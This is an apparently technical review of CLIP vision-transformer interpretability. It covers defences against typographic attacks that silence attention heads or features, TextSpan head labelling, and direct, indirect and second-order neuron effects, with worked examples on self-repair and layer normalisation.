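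To find the responsible heads, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the patches fell on the text. They then silenced the heads one at a time, from the highest score down. To silence a head, they set its contribution to the class token to zero and left the patch tokens unchanged. They restored a head if silencing it did not improve accuracy on attacked images, and they stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point or when silencing ten heads in a row had not helped.

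The procedure silenced between 4.5% and 10.1% of a model's heads (8 of 144 in the smallest model). Across five models, accuracy on attacked ImageNet-100 pictures rose by 16.7 to 22.1 points, and accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than 1 point. ViT-G improved the most, from 46.7% to 68.8% on attacked pictures.

In a second experiment, the researchers left the heads on but changed how much attention the class token gave to itself rather than to the patches. The more attention it gave to itself, the less effective the attacks were. The head with the highest score in the smallest model seems to make a similar adjustment without intervention. It gives the patches more attention when the picture contains text, including the watermarks and copyright tags in some ordinary ImageNet pictures. Together, these results are strong evidence that the heads help cause the misclassifications.

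The heads do not carry all of the word's influence, though. As a comparison, Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each attacked image and blurred whatever text it found. The blurred patches still cover part of the object, but the word is mostly unreadable. Blurring beat silencing in every model:

| Model | Attacked, no defence | Heads silenced | Text blurred | Ordinary images, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
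| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% |

In ViT-B the difference between silencing and blurring is under 2 points, so the eight silenced heads account for most of the damage the word does. In ViT-G the difference is almost 11 points, which suggests that much of the word's effect doesn't depend on the silenced heads.

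Blurring has to run on every image, while silencing changes the model once and adds no further computation. But silencing takes away much of CLIP's ability to read. When ViT-B had to identify photographed words from a short list of candidates, its accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. Hufe and colleagues recommend their altered models only where misleading text is a greater danger than losing the ability to read. One possible use is in medicine. Misleading text cut the accuracy of a CLIP model for detecting melanoma from 84.1% to 62.1% on one set of images, and silencing heads brought it back to 81.4%.

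### Silencing features instead of heads

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) used sparse features to defend CLIP against written-word attacks. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features on the last layer of ViT-B/32 and looked for features that were more active on attacked pictures than on ordinary ones. They added to this set other features that pointed in similar directions, then set all 495 (about 1% of the total) to zero.

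Accuracy rose from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT (110 photographs of objects with sticky notes), and from 54% to 79% on a third set of sticky-note pictures. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. An earlier defence called Defense-Prefix, which learns an extra token to place before each class name in the text encoder, scored 73%, 66% and 83% on the same sets. The two defences together reached 73%, 67% and 88%.

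Joseph and colleagues thus removed a similar problem at the end of the network, after the heads had run. Their result shows that the influence of written words can be partly separated from the rest of the representation at that point, but not which components introduced it.

### The two head-localisation papers of 2026

The method of Hufe and colleagues ranks heads by where their attention falls, but a head can attend to a text patch without copying anything about the word. In the July paper, Liu and colleagues also took account of what each patch supplies. They chose a direction u in a head's output space and calculated

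$$\text{attribution of patch } j = a_j\,(V_j - F), \qquad F = \sum_k a_k V_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the class token's attention weight on token j, $V_j$ is how much of direction u that token supplies, and F is the head's total output along u. The attribution for patch j is the rate at which F changes as the head's pre-softmax attention score for that patch increases. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between a text patch with V = 4 and a background patch with V = 0. Then F = 2, and the attributions are 1 for the text and −1 for the background. If both patches had V = 4, both attributions would be zero, even though half the attention is on the text.

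A head's score compares the average positive attribution on text patches with that on the other patches. Liu and colleagues averaged the score over random directions, 16 for each dimension of the head's output, and needed only 1,280 unlabelled images with added text. From the last fifth of the layers, they picked heads that scored well above the others in the same layer. They then made the class token attend only to itself in those heads.

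Liu, Ye and colleagues replaced the random directions with trained ones in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026). They trained a sparse network that gives each head its own set of features. Besides the text score, they used a clarity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are. Images that have only writing in common tend to look different, so a low clarity score suggests that a head responds to text. Another version of the method silences a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text.

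The table gives average accuracy over the same five OpenCLIP models:

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Ordinary ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 55.1% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify, as first published | 68.5% | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| July: random directions | 71.7% | 74.7% | 81.0% |
| November: text score | 70.8% | 71.6% | 81.1% |
| November: clarity score | 69.9% | 70.9% | 80.5% |
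| November: clarity score, silencing only when needed | 67.7% | 68.4% | 81.4% |

The methods in both papers beat the earlier defences on RTA-100. PAINT has too few images for differences of two or three points to be meaningful. In the largest model, silencing the heads with low clarity scores lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.3 points, a loss that the averages don't show. Silencing them only when needed reduced the loss to 0.4 points.

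The two are separate papers from one project. They share six authors, the text score, the way of redirecting attention and largely the same tests, so their agreement is not an independent replication. The November paper adds the trained features, the clarity score and several controls, and does not cite the July paper. Their results on the third set of sticky-note pictures can't be compared directly, because the same five models start from an average of 51.3% in July and 45.6% in November.

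The controls in the November paper are its most useful addition. Liu and colleagues silenced 20 random sets of late heads in each model, each the same size as the set chosen by the clarity score. On average, this changed accuracy on attacked pictures by between −5.1 and +7.9 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.9 to 11.6 points. Silencing the chosen heads raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points on a closely related set of pictures. It lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly, which suggests that these heads contribute little to recognising objects.

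In another control, the researchers replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes. The ranking of the heads stayed almost the same in ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.98) and similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79). Heads with high text scores therefore respond to the look of writing, whether or not it is readable. In ViT-B/16, even a blank border gave a fairly good ranking, so some of its "text" heads may simply attend to the edges of the picture, where the words were.

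The text score does not need the trained features. A simpler ranking, which used the attributions without learned features, predicted the effect of silencing each head slightly better. This may explain why random directions worked so well in July. The clarity score does depend on the trained features, and it gave the best ranking in ViT-B/16.

### Larger systems that use a vision encoder

Silencing a head's output to the class token does little for systems that also pass the patch tokens to a language model. When Liu and colleagues tested such systems in both 2026 papers, they therefore set the whole output of the chosen heads to zero. They used questions from RIO-Bench, a set of pictures with misleading text. Gemma 3 12B answered about 95% of questions correctly on clean pictures and about half on the easiest misleading ones.

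In July, the intervention raised average accuracy on misleading pictures by 1 to 1.7 points in the Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL models and barely changed it in InternVL3.5. The November paper compared silencing the chosen heads in Gemma 3 12B with silencing an equal number of random ones. On the easiest misleading pictures, accuracy was 50.7% with no heads silenced, 51.7% with the chosen heads silenced and 51.8% with random heads silenced. The choice of heads mattered only on the hardest pictures. The small gains in these models are therefore poor evidence that the method has found the heads that process written words.

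Even heads that a model needs for reading may have a wider function. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, found that four vision-language models could not transcribe words without certain heads in their language-model part. When they forced these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model produced the word "feathers". The heads seem to turn many kinds of image content into words. They are not part of a CLIP encoder, but the experiment shows why a test that uses only text can make a general component look specialised.

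### What the head studies imply for the 2021 explanation

The ResNet neurons that Goh and colleagues studied come just before the network's only attention layer, so convolutional layers must do most of the processing needed to recognise a word before that point. In a vision transformer, a small group of attention heads in later layers carries much of the word's influence to the class token, so the 2021 explanation would need changes to apply to transformers.

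The head studies do not rule out shared neurons. Even if one neuron represented both a pizza and the word "pizza", silencing the heads that carry the word might not harm the recognition of real pizzas. The neuron could fire both at the patches with the word and at those with the food, and different heads could carry its output from each place. Silencing the text heads would then remove only the output from the patches with the word.

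The evidence is compatible with transformers using the same neurons for written words and objects, but they could also use separate ones. None of these studies ran the experiment needed to decide between the two, which would silence particular neurons at the patch tokens, leave the attention heads unchanged, and measure both the attack's success and the recognition of the real object.

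## Why a neuron's direct effect and its removal both hide what it does

Researchers need to measure what a single neuron contributes to the image embedding before they can learn whether it represents both a written word and the object the word names. A neuron's direct effect is what it adds to the embedding through the residual stream alone. Its indirect effect is how much the embedding changes when researchers replace the neuron's activation with an average and recompute everything later in the network. In CLIP's vision transformers, both effects can be near zero for a neuron that matters.

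### The image embedding as a sum

Because each step of a vision transformer adds to the residual stream, Gandelsman and colleagues could write the embedding M(I) of an image I as a sum:

$$M(I) = P\,[Z^{0}]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\text{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\text{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})]_{cls}$$

The subscript "cls" refers to the class token. The first term is the class token's starting vector, which is the same for every image. The second is what the attention steps of all L layers add to it, and the third is what the MLP steps add.

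The attention part splits further, because an attention step is itself a sum over heads and tokens:

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\text{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{cls} = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = a_i^{l,h}(I)\; P\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

Each vector $c_{i,l,h}$ is what head h of layer l copies from token i into the embedding, and it lies in the joint space. ViT-L-14 has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 tokens, so there are about 99,000 of these vectors.

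Adding up these contributions over tokens gives one vector per head, and adding them up over layers and heads gives one vector per image patch. The patch vectors can show which parts of a picture raised its score for a text, and Gandelsman and colleagues also used them to segment objects. The head and patch views can be combined. For example, one head has a direction labelled "Photo taken in Paris, France", and in a picture of the Eiffel Tower, the patches that contribute to this direction are the ones that show the tower.

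The sum is exact for an ordinary vision transformer if the terms include the final layer normalisation. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) points out that the sum does not directly apply to transformers whose attention works within windows or on a grid.

### Which terms distinguish one image from another

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the terms by mean-ablation on three OpenCLIP models. They replaced all the MLP terms at once with their averages over the ImageNet validation images. They also tested the class-token terms, in which a head copies from the class token to itself. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet:

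| Model | Nothing replaced | MLP terms replaced | Class-token terms replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

Replacing the MLP terms lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.2 points. The researchers then replaced the attention terms from the first layer upwards. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four layers, where it fell sharply. Most of the information that separates one image from another therefore enters the class token in the last four attention layers. The heads in those layers copy nearly all of it from patch tokens.

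### Labelling a head with TextSpan

Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan that labels each head's contribution with a list of texts. It needs the head's output on many images and a pool of candidate texts. Their pool held 3,498 general image descriptions written by ChatGPT. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Project the text embeddings onto the space that the head's outputs span.
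2. Take the dot product of each text with the head's output on every image, and calculate its variance across the images.
3. Choose the text with the highest variance.
4. Remove the direction of that text from all the head's outputs and from all the other texts, then return to step 2.

The algorithm uses variance because a constant contribution doesn't help to tell images apart. Step 4 stops it from choosing several texts that mean much the same thing. Suppose a head's outputs on four images are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the pool has three texts:

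| Text | Vector | Variance in round 1 | Vector after round 1 | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an oval" | (1, 0) | 4.5 (chosen) | | |
| "a circle" | (0.8, 0.6) | 3.06 | (0, 0.6) | 0.18 |
| "a red object" | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 (chosen) |

"A circle" comes second in round 1 only because it overlaps with "an oval". Once that overlap is gone, "a red object" explains more of what is left than "a circle" does.

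The researchers ran TextSpan on the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L-14. For head 1 of layer 22, the first five texts were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval", "Rectangular object" and "A sphere", so this head seems to specialise in shapes. For head 8 of the same layer, the first five texts all described photos with a letter in them (V, F, D, T and X).

To check how much the texts capture, Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's output in the space spanned by its 60 chosen texts. Accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model. They had also replaced the MLP terms and the earlier attention layers with averages, which accounts for some of the loss. Lists of common English words did worse than the descriptions, as did random vectors.

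A stronger test of the labels used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. CLIP tends to misclassify waterbirds shown on land. The researchers replaced the direct contributions of heads whose texts described places with averages. In ViT-L-14, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Replacing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. The gain was much smaller in ViT-H-14, from 37.2% to 43.3%, but replacing random heads there gave no gain.

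Not every head has a clear role. The texts for head 4 of layer 21 include dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no single role, that the pool may lack the right description, or that the head may make sense only together with others.

The labels also depend on how well image and text directions line up. CLIP-style models tend to place image and text embeddings in separate regions of the joint space. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) warns that an internal direction may therefore not align with the text for its own concept, and subtracts the average text embedding before making comparisons.

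### Why the neurons remain unexplained

ViT-B/32 has 144 attention heads but 36,864 neurons, far too many to label by reading lists of texts. There is also a deeper problem, which is that a neuron's direct effect has little to do with how CLIP tells images apart. The direct effect of neuron n in layer l is what the neuron writes to the class token (token 0), multiplied by P:

$$P\,e_0^{l,n} = p_0^{l,n}(I)\; P\,w^{l,n}$$

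It would be easy to find a text for the vector $P\,w^{l,n}$ because the vector never changes, but that text would describe a contribution whose variation hardly affects the classification.

In their study of second-order effects, Gandelsman and colleagues call the direct effects of the MLP layers close to constant. The ablation is only limited evidence for this, because it measures accuracy on 1,000 classes and a contribution could vary a lot without changing the predicted class. The ablation also lowered ViT-B-16's accuracy by 3.2 points, which shows that some of the variation is useful.

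A neuron with a small direct effect can still be important, because the formula counts only its activation on the class token. Its output on patch tokens has no direct effect, but can reach the embedding through a later attention head.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a patch that shows a beak, and a later head gives that patch an attention weight of 0.25. The head then passes on the neuron's output weight vector, scaled by 0.25 × 4 = 1 and transformed by the head's matrix. In the sum above, this contribution is counted in the head's term $c_{i,l,h}$, because the token $z_i$ already contains the neuron's output. Replacing the MLP terms with averages therefore does not change it.

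The ablations therefore show where information enters the class token, but not which components produced it. Late heads copy mostly from patch tokens, which neurons in earlier layers have already written to. Neurons in the last layer are the only ones that cannot affect the embedding through patch tokens, because no attention step follows them.

### An exact formula for neurons on the class token

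A paper from November 2026 gives an exact version of the direct effect that includes the final layer normalisation. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, present a method for matching images with captions when part of the image or caption is missing. In an appendix on neurons, they prove that for every input the embedding, before scaling to length one, is

$$\hat{z} = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)} \sum_{n} a_n\, \xi_n + \hat{z}_{\circ}, \qquad \xi_n = P\,(\gamma \odot C\,w_n)$$

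Here x is the class token's final state, and σ(x) is the standard deviation of its entries, with a tiny constant added for stability. Neuron n has activation $a_n$ on the class token and output weight vector $w_n$. The matrix C subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, and γ holds the learned scales of the normalisation. The remainder $\hat{z}_{\circ}$ contains everything else, including what attention heads bring from the patches.

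The formula gives each neuron a contribution that depends on the image, which is compatible with the claim that direct effects are nearly constant. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds whether a neuron's activation stays between 2.0 and 2.1 on every image or ranges from 0 to 10. Only a measurement across images, such as mean-ablation, can show how much the contributions vary.

Because σ(x) in the formula differs between images, even a neuron with a constant activation contributes a vector whose length changes slightly. But the vector's direction stays the same, and the same factor scales every other neuron's contribution. The formula covers only class-token activations, so a neuron's effect through the patches is still hidden in the remainder.

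### Removing the neuron

The indirect effect counts every route from the neuron to the embedding. To measure it, researchers run the encoder normally and record the embedding. They then run it again with the neuron's activation on each token replaced by its average for that token over a set of images. All later attention weights, neurons and normalisations are recalculated, and the indirect effect is the difference between the two embeddings:

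$$M(I) - M\big(I \mid p_i^{l,n} = \bar{p}_i^{\,l,n} \text{ for every token } i\big)$$

The bar marks an average. Researchers who study language models often call this quantity the total effect and use "indirect effect" only for the part that does not travel directly through the residual stream.

This measurement can miss an important neuron if other neurons carry the same information. Such redundancy can hide the neuron's role even if the rest of the network doesn't react to its removal. In the earlier example of a dog photograph, the score was 2.8 for "dog" and 2.2 for "cat". Suppose ten neurons each add 0.1 to the score for "dog" and nothing to the score for "cat". Removing one of them lowers the "dog" score to 2.7, and the label stays the same. Removing all ten lowers it to 1.8, and the label becomes "cat". If we measured only accuracy and removed one neuron at a time, all ten would look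 useless.

Removal can also improve results. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports removing each of the 144 heads of a CLIP ViT-B model in turn. Removing a single harmful head raised the model's average recall in matching images with text by up to 1.2%. A component whose removal has almost no effect on average may therefore still help on some images and hurt on others.

### Two neurons that back each other up

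In self-repair, other components change their behaviour when one is removed, and this can hide a neuron's role completely. Suppose neuron A fires on patches that show snow, and neuron B sits one layer later. Let u be the amount of snow visible in a patch, which is 4 in a snowy picture and 0 otherwise. The two activations are

$$A = u, \qquad B = \max(0,\; u - A)$$

B fires only when the patch shows snow that A has not already reported. Both neurons write the same vector, and a later head copies it to the class token, so that the score for "snow" is 0.5 × (A + B). If one picture in a hundred is snowy, the average activation is 0.04 for A and 0 for B. For a snowy picture, the results are:

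| Activation replaced by its average | A | B | Score for "snow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A | 0.04 | 3.96 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |

Removing either neuron alone has little apparent effect, but removing both eliminates almost the whole score. Their direct effects don't reveal their role either, because both neurons act on a patch token and have zero direct effect.

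In the intact network, though, A is more important than B. A's output, multiplied by the head's weight of 0.5, supplies the entire score of 2, and B supplies nothing. Following A's output through the head, with everything else held fixed, would correctly measure A's contribution for this picture, but it would not show that B would take over if A were removed.

### Evidence for self-repair

The best evidence for self-repair comes from language models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured how far the score of the model's preferred next word fell. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct effect. This was surprising because removing a layer should also disrupt the later layers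 that depend on it.

Removing an attention layer sometimes made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, also lowered it less once the support for that word was gone. In the middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

Backups can be hard to find even when researchers look for them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a known case in the small language model GPT-2. When John gives a drink to someone in a sentence, three attention heads help the model answer "Mary" instead of "John". The right name normally outscores the wrong one by 2.57. Removing the three heads changes that lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would predict.

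Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation, gradient and effect when removed alone. Their method first removes the main heads, then looks for heads whose removal now matters more. It ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

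Researchers disagree about whether backups switch on when a component is removed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most of them are counterweights, which counteract a component while it is present and stop when it is removed. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to a score and a counterweight subtracts half of whatever the neuron adds. The score is 2, and removing the neuron lowers it by 2, even though the neuron was adding 4.

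Ahmad and colleagues tested the two accounts by changing a key neuron's activation in steps instead of deleting it. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change. In four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 later components they tested responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those were counterweights. They chose these components because their outputs were linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. On either account, removing a component understates its contribution.

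Removal sometimes reveals a neuron's role. In Llama-3-8B, one of those models, replacing a single neuron's activation with the one it would have for the opposite statement cut the margin in favour of the right verdict by 52.7%. A large indirect effect is therefore good evidence that a neuron matters, but a small one is weak evidence that it doesn't.

There is less evidence from vision models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that an image model combining attention with another type of layer compensates when whole blocks are removed. The compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance. That model is not a CLIP encoder, and a block is much larger than a neuron.

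Gandelsman and colleagues found that mean-ablating the indirect effects of one layer's neurons in CLIP ViT-B/32 reduced accuracy less than mean-ablating only their effects through later attention heads. They attribute the difference to self-repair but did not identify the components that compensate.

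## Calculating a neuron's effect through later attention heads

Gandelsman and colleagues avoided both problems by tracing what a neuron adds to each token through each later attention layer separately to the image embedding. They kept the attention weights that CLIP had computed for that image and added up the results. They call this total the neuron's second-order effect. It includes the neuron's output on patch tokens, which the direct effect leaves out. Measuring it doesn't change the network, so other components don't compensate for a removed neuron.

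"Second-order" refers to the two components on each path, a neuron and then an attention head. If a neuron's activations all double and the attention weights stay the same, its second-order effect doubles rather than quadruples.

### The derivation

The calculation depends on a property of attention that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described for small language models. A head's attention weights determine which tokens it copies from, and its matrix determines what it copies. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model. The first records the attention weights, and the second uses them whatever the tokens contain. In the second run, a head's output for a sum of vectors is the sum of its outputs for each vector, so we can calculate what the head does with one neuron's output separately from the rest of the token.

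1. Neuron n of layer l adds the vector $p_i^{l,n}(I)\,w^{l,n}$ to token i. The residual stream is a running sum, so this vector is still one of the terms in token i when a later layer l′ receives it.
2. Head h of layer l′ multiplies token i by the matrix $W_{VO}^{l',h}$ and by the attention weight $a_i^{l',h}(I)$, and adds the result to the class token. The neuron's part of that result is $a_i^{l',h}(I)\,p_i^{l,n}(I)\,W_{VO}^{l',h}w^{l,n}$.
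3. The residual stream carries this vector to the end of the network, where the projection P maps it into the joint space.
4. Adding up the results for all tokens, heads and later layers gives the second-order effect, $\phi_n^l(I)$.

$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_{h,\,i}\;\big[a_i^{l',h}(I)\,p_i^{l,n}(I)\big]\;\big[P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big]$$

The first bracket contains two numbers that change with the image, the neuron's activation on token i and the head's attention to that token. The second contains only learned weights, so anyone with the model can calculate this vector without running a single image. The vector doesn't depend on the token, which lets us group the terms by head:

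$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l',h} s^{l',h}(I)\; v^{l',h}, \qquad s^{l',h}(I) = \sum_i p_i^{l,n}(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I), \qquad v^{l',h} = P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}$$

Because a head's attention weights sum to one, s is a weighted average of the neuron's activations. A neuron that fires strongly on one patch will have almost no second-order effect if no later head attends to that patch.

Three layers, with 36 heads in total, follow the ninth layer of ViT-B/32. The model has 50 tokens, so the full sum for a neuron in the ninth layer has 1,800 terms, but it uses only 36 different vectors. The sum includes the class token (i = 0) because a later head can copy from the class token back to the class token. A neuron in the last layer has no second-order effect.

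Apart from layer normalisation, the second-order effect is an exact part of the embedding. Each head's contribution to the embedding comes from whole tokens, and the formula isolates the part of each token that one neuron added. The rest of the token comes from the original patch, earlier attention steps and other neurons. The second-order effects of all the neurons therefore don't add up to the whole embedding.

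### A worked example

Suppose an image has three tokens and two later heads. Head A attends to the tokens with weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and its fixed vector for the neuron is (1, 0). Head B attends with weights (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and its fixed vector is (0.6, 0.8). If the neuron's activations on the three tokens are (0, 2, 1), the weighted averages are

$$s^A = 0.2 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 = 1.3, \qquad s^B = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.5$$

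The second-order effect is 1.3 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.4). In another image, the attention weights happen to be the same, but the activations are (0, 1, 4):

| Activations | Weighted average, head A | Weighted average, head B | Second-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1) | 1.3 | 0.5 | (1.6, 0.4) |
| (0, 1, 4) | 1.7 | 1.3 | (2.48, 1.04) |

The second effect is longer than the first and points about 9 degrees away from it. Head A still contributes a multiple of (1, 0) and head B a multiple of (0.6, 0.8). The direction changes because head A's average is 2.6 times head B's in the first image but only 1.3 times in the second.

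A change this small can alter which text best describes the neuron. Suppose "snow" has the text embedding (1, 0) and "ice" has (0.8, 0.6). In the first image, the neuron adds 1.6 to the score for "snow" and 1.52 to that for "ice". In the second, it adds 2.48 to "snow" and 2.61 to "ice".

Each path from the neuron through a single head therefore has a fixed direction, but the sum over heads may not. The sum stays close to one direction if a single head supplies most of it, if the heads' fixed vectors are nearly parallel, or if the weighted averages rise and fall together from image to image. The formula doesn't guarantee any of these conditions, so researchers have to measure how much a neuron's direction varies.

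CLIP's ResNets show that the variation can matter. Bu and Gandelsman replaced the contribution of every neuron-head pair in RN50x16 with its best approximation along one direction. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 70.7%, as it had to, because the algebra already gives each pair a fixed direction. When they instead summed each neuron's contributions over all heads and approximated the total along one direction per neuron, accuracy fell to 66.9%. The size of that drop can't be derived from the formula, and it may differ in a vision transformer.

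### Layer normalisation

The derivation so far leaves out layer normalisation, which for a token x is

$$LN(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's entries, γ and β are learned vectors, and ε is a tiny constant. Gandelsman and colleagues rewrite this as a scale A and an offset B:

$$LN(x) = A \odot x + B, \qquad A = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad B = \beta - \mu A$$

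The scale is easy to deal with because it multiplies every term of the token's sum separately. If A′ is the scale before the attention step and A is the scale before P, the fixed vector $P\,W_{VO}w$ becomes

$$P\big(A \odot W_{VO}(A' \odot w)\big)$$

This vector is no longer strictly fixed, since σ varies between images and tokens. But σ scales all the entries equally, so it changes the length of a path's contribution but not its direction. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point about language models, where layer normalisation can be merged into the neighbouring weights except for a varying scale factor.

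The offset belongs to the token as a whole, and no calculation can determine how much of it one neuron caused. Gandelsman and colleagues split it equally among the c neurons that could have contributed to the token, assigning B/c to each. For the tenth layer of ViT-B/32, c would be 27,648, the number of neurons in the first nine layers.

An equal split is a convention, and another convention would give some neurons a different direction. Suppose two neurons write (6, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −1) to an otherwise empty token. The sum is (6, 1, −1), with a mean of 2, so normalisation subtracts 2 from every entry. We can divide this subtraction in two ways:

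| Method | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1 from every entry of each vector | (5, −1, −1) | (−1, 0, −2) | (4, −1, −3) |
| Subtract each vector's own mean | (4, −2, −2) | (0, 1, −1) | (4, −1, −3) |

The exact formula that Mao and colleagues proved for direct effects uses the second method. With thousands of neurons, each equal share is tiny, so the equal split barely changes a neuron's own mean.

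Gandelsman and colleagues argue that most of these corrections add constants, which don't affect many of their experiments. For example, mean-ablation compares a neuron's effect with its own average, so a constant cancels out. The argument is only approximate, because B contains μ and σ, so it varies slightly between images. Their appendix also has a discrepancy, because the printed formula multiplies each neuron's share of the offset by that neuron's activation and the attention weight, which would make the shares neither constant nor equal. The shares are so small that this is unlikely to affect the results much.

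### Computing cost

One ordinary run of CLIP on an image gives all the activations and attention weights that the formula needs for every neuron. Measuring indirect effects one neuron at a time takes much more computation, because researchers must rerun the later layers for each neuron on each image. For the 3,072 neurons in one layer of ViT-B/32 and 5,000 images, this would take about 15 million partial runs.

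Gandelsman and colleagues used about 5,000 images and ran all their experiments on one Nvidia A100 GPU. The method needs no training, so its running time is proportional to the number of images and the time CLIP takes to process each one. The longest experiment, in which they mean-ablated the second-order effects of ViT-L-14 layer by layer, took five days. Much of the computational burden comes from the amount of data, since the second-order effects of one layer of ViT-B/32 on 5,000 images come to almost 8 billion numbers.

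### Neurons that change where heads attend

The formula treats the attention weights as fixed, but neurons help determine them. A head computes a query from the class token and a key from each token, then scores each token by the dot product of the query and that token's key. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights. A neuron's output on a patch contributes to that patch's key, so it can make the head attend to the patch more or less. Its output on the class token can similarly change the query.

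Suppose a head would add 4 to the score for "dog" if it attended only to one patch, and nothing if it attended only to another. With equal attention to both, the head adds 2. If a neuron then raises the first patch's attention score by 2.2, the attention weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the head adds 3.6. If the head's matrix $W_{VO}$ maps the neuron's output vector to zero, the neuron has no second-order effect through this head, even though it raised the score for "dog" by 1.6 by changing the attention weights.

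Some CLIP neurons seem to work mainly by redirecting attention. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) studied patch tokens whose vectors grow unusually long partway through the network. These tokens usually lie in plain areas such as the background, and the class token attends to them strongly. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, fewer than ten neurons in one layer seemed to produce most of the extra length. Jiang and colleagues call these few neurons register neurons.

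Setting these neurons to zero lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%. When Jiang and colleagues instead moved the activations to an extra blank token outside the image, accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The network evidently needs a token to hold these high-norm vectors, but that token doesn't have to represent any part of the image. They conclude that the neurons' role does not depend on the image's content, and that comparing their activations with image features could not reveal that role.

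The same neurons can suppress part of a picture. Jiang and colleagues changed roughly 0.02% of the neurons in OpenAI's CLIP to move the long vectors onto the patches that contained misleading words. This lowered the success rate of typographic attacks on RTA-100 from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same rate as when they painted over the words.

A text description of a register neuron's second-order effect would capture little of this role. However, the study did not calculate second-order effects, so it doesn't show how large they are for these neurons. It also did not separate changes in attention from the neurons' other influences on later layers.

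Research on language models gives more direct evidence that holding attention weights fixed can hide the important step. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) reexamined an earlier method of theirs that also held the weights fixed. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended with "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The earlier method traced this answer to the first "Sally" but could not show why the heads had attended to that word.

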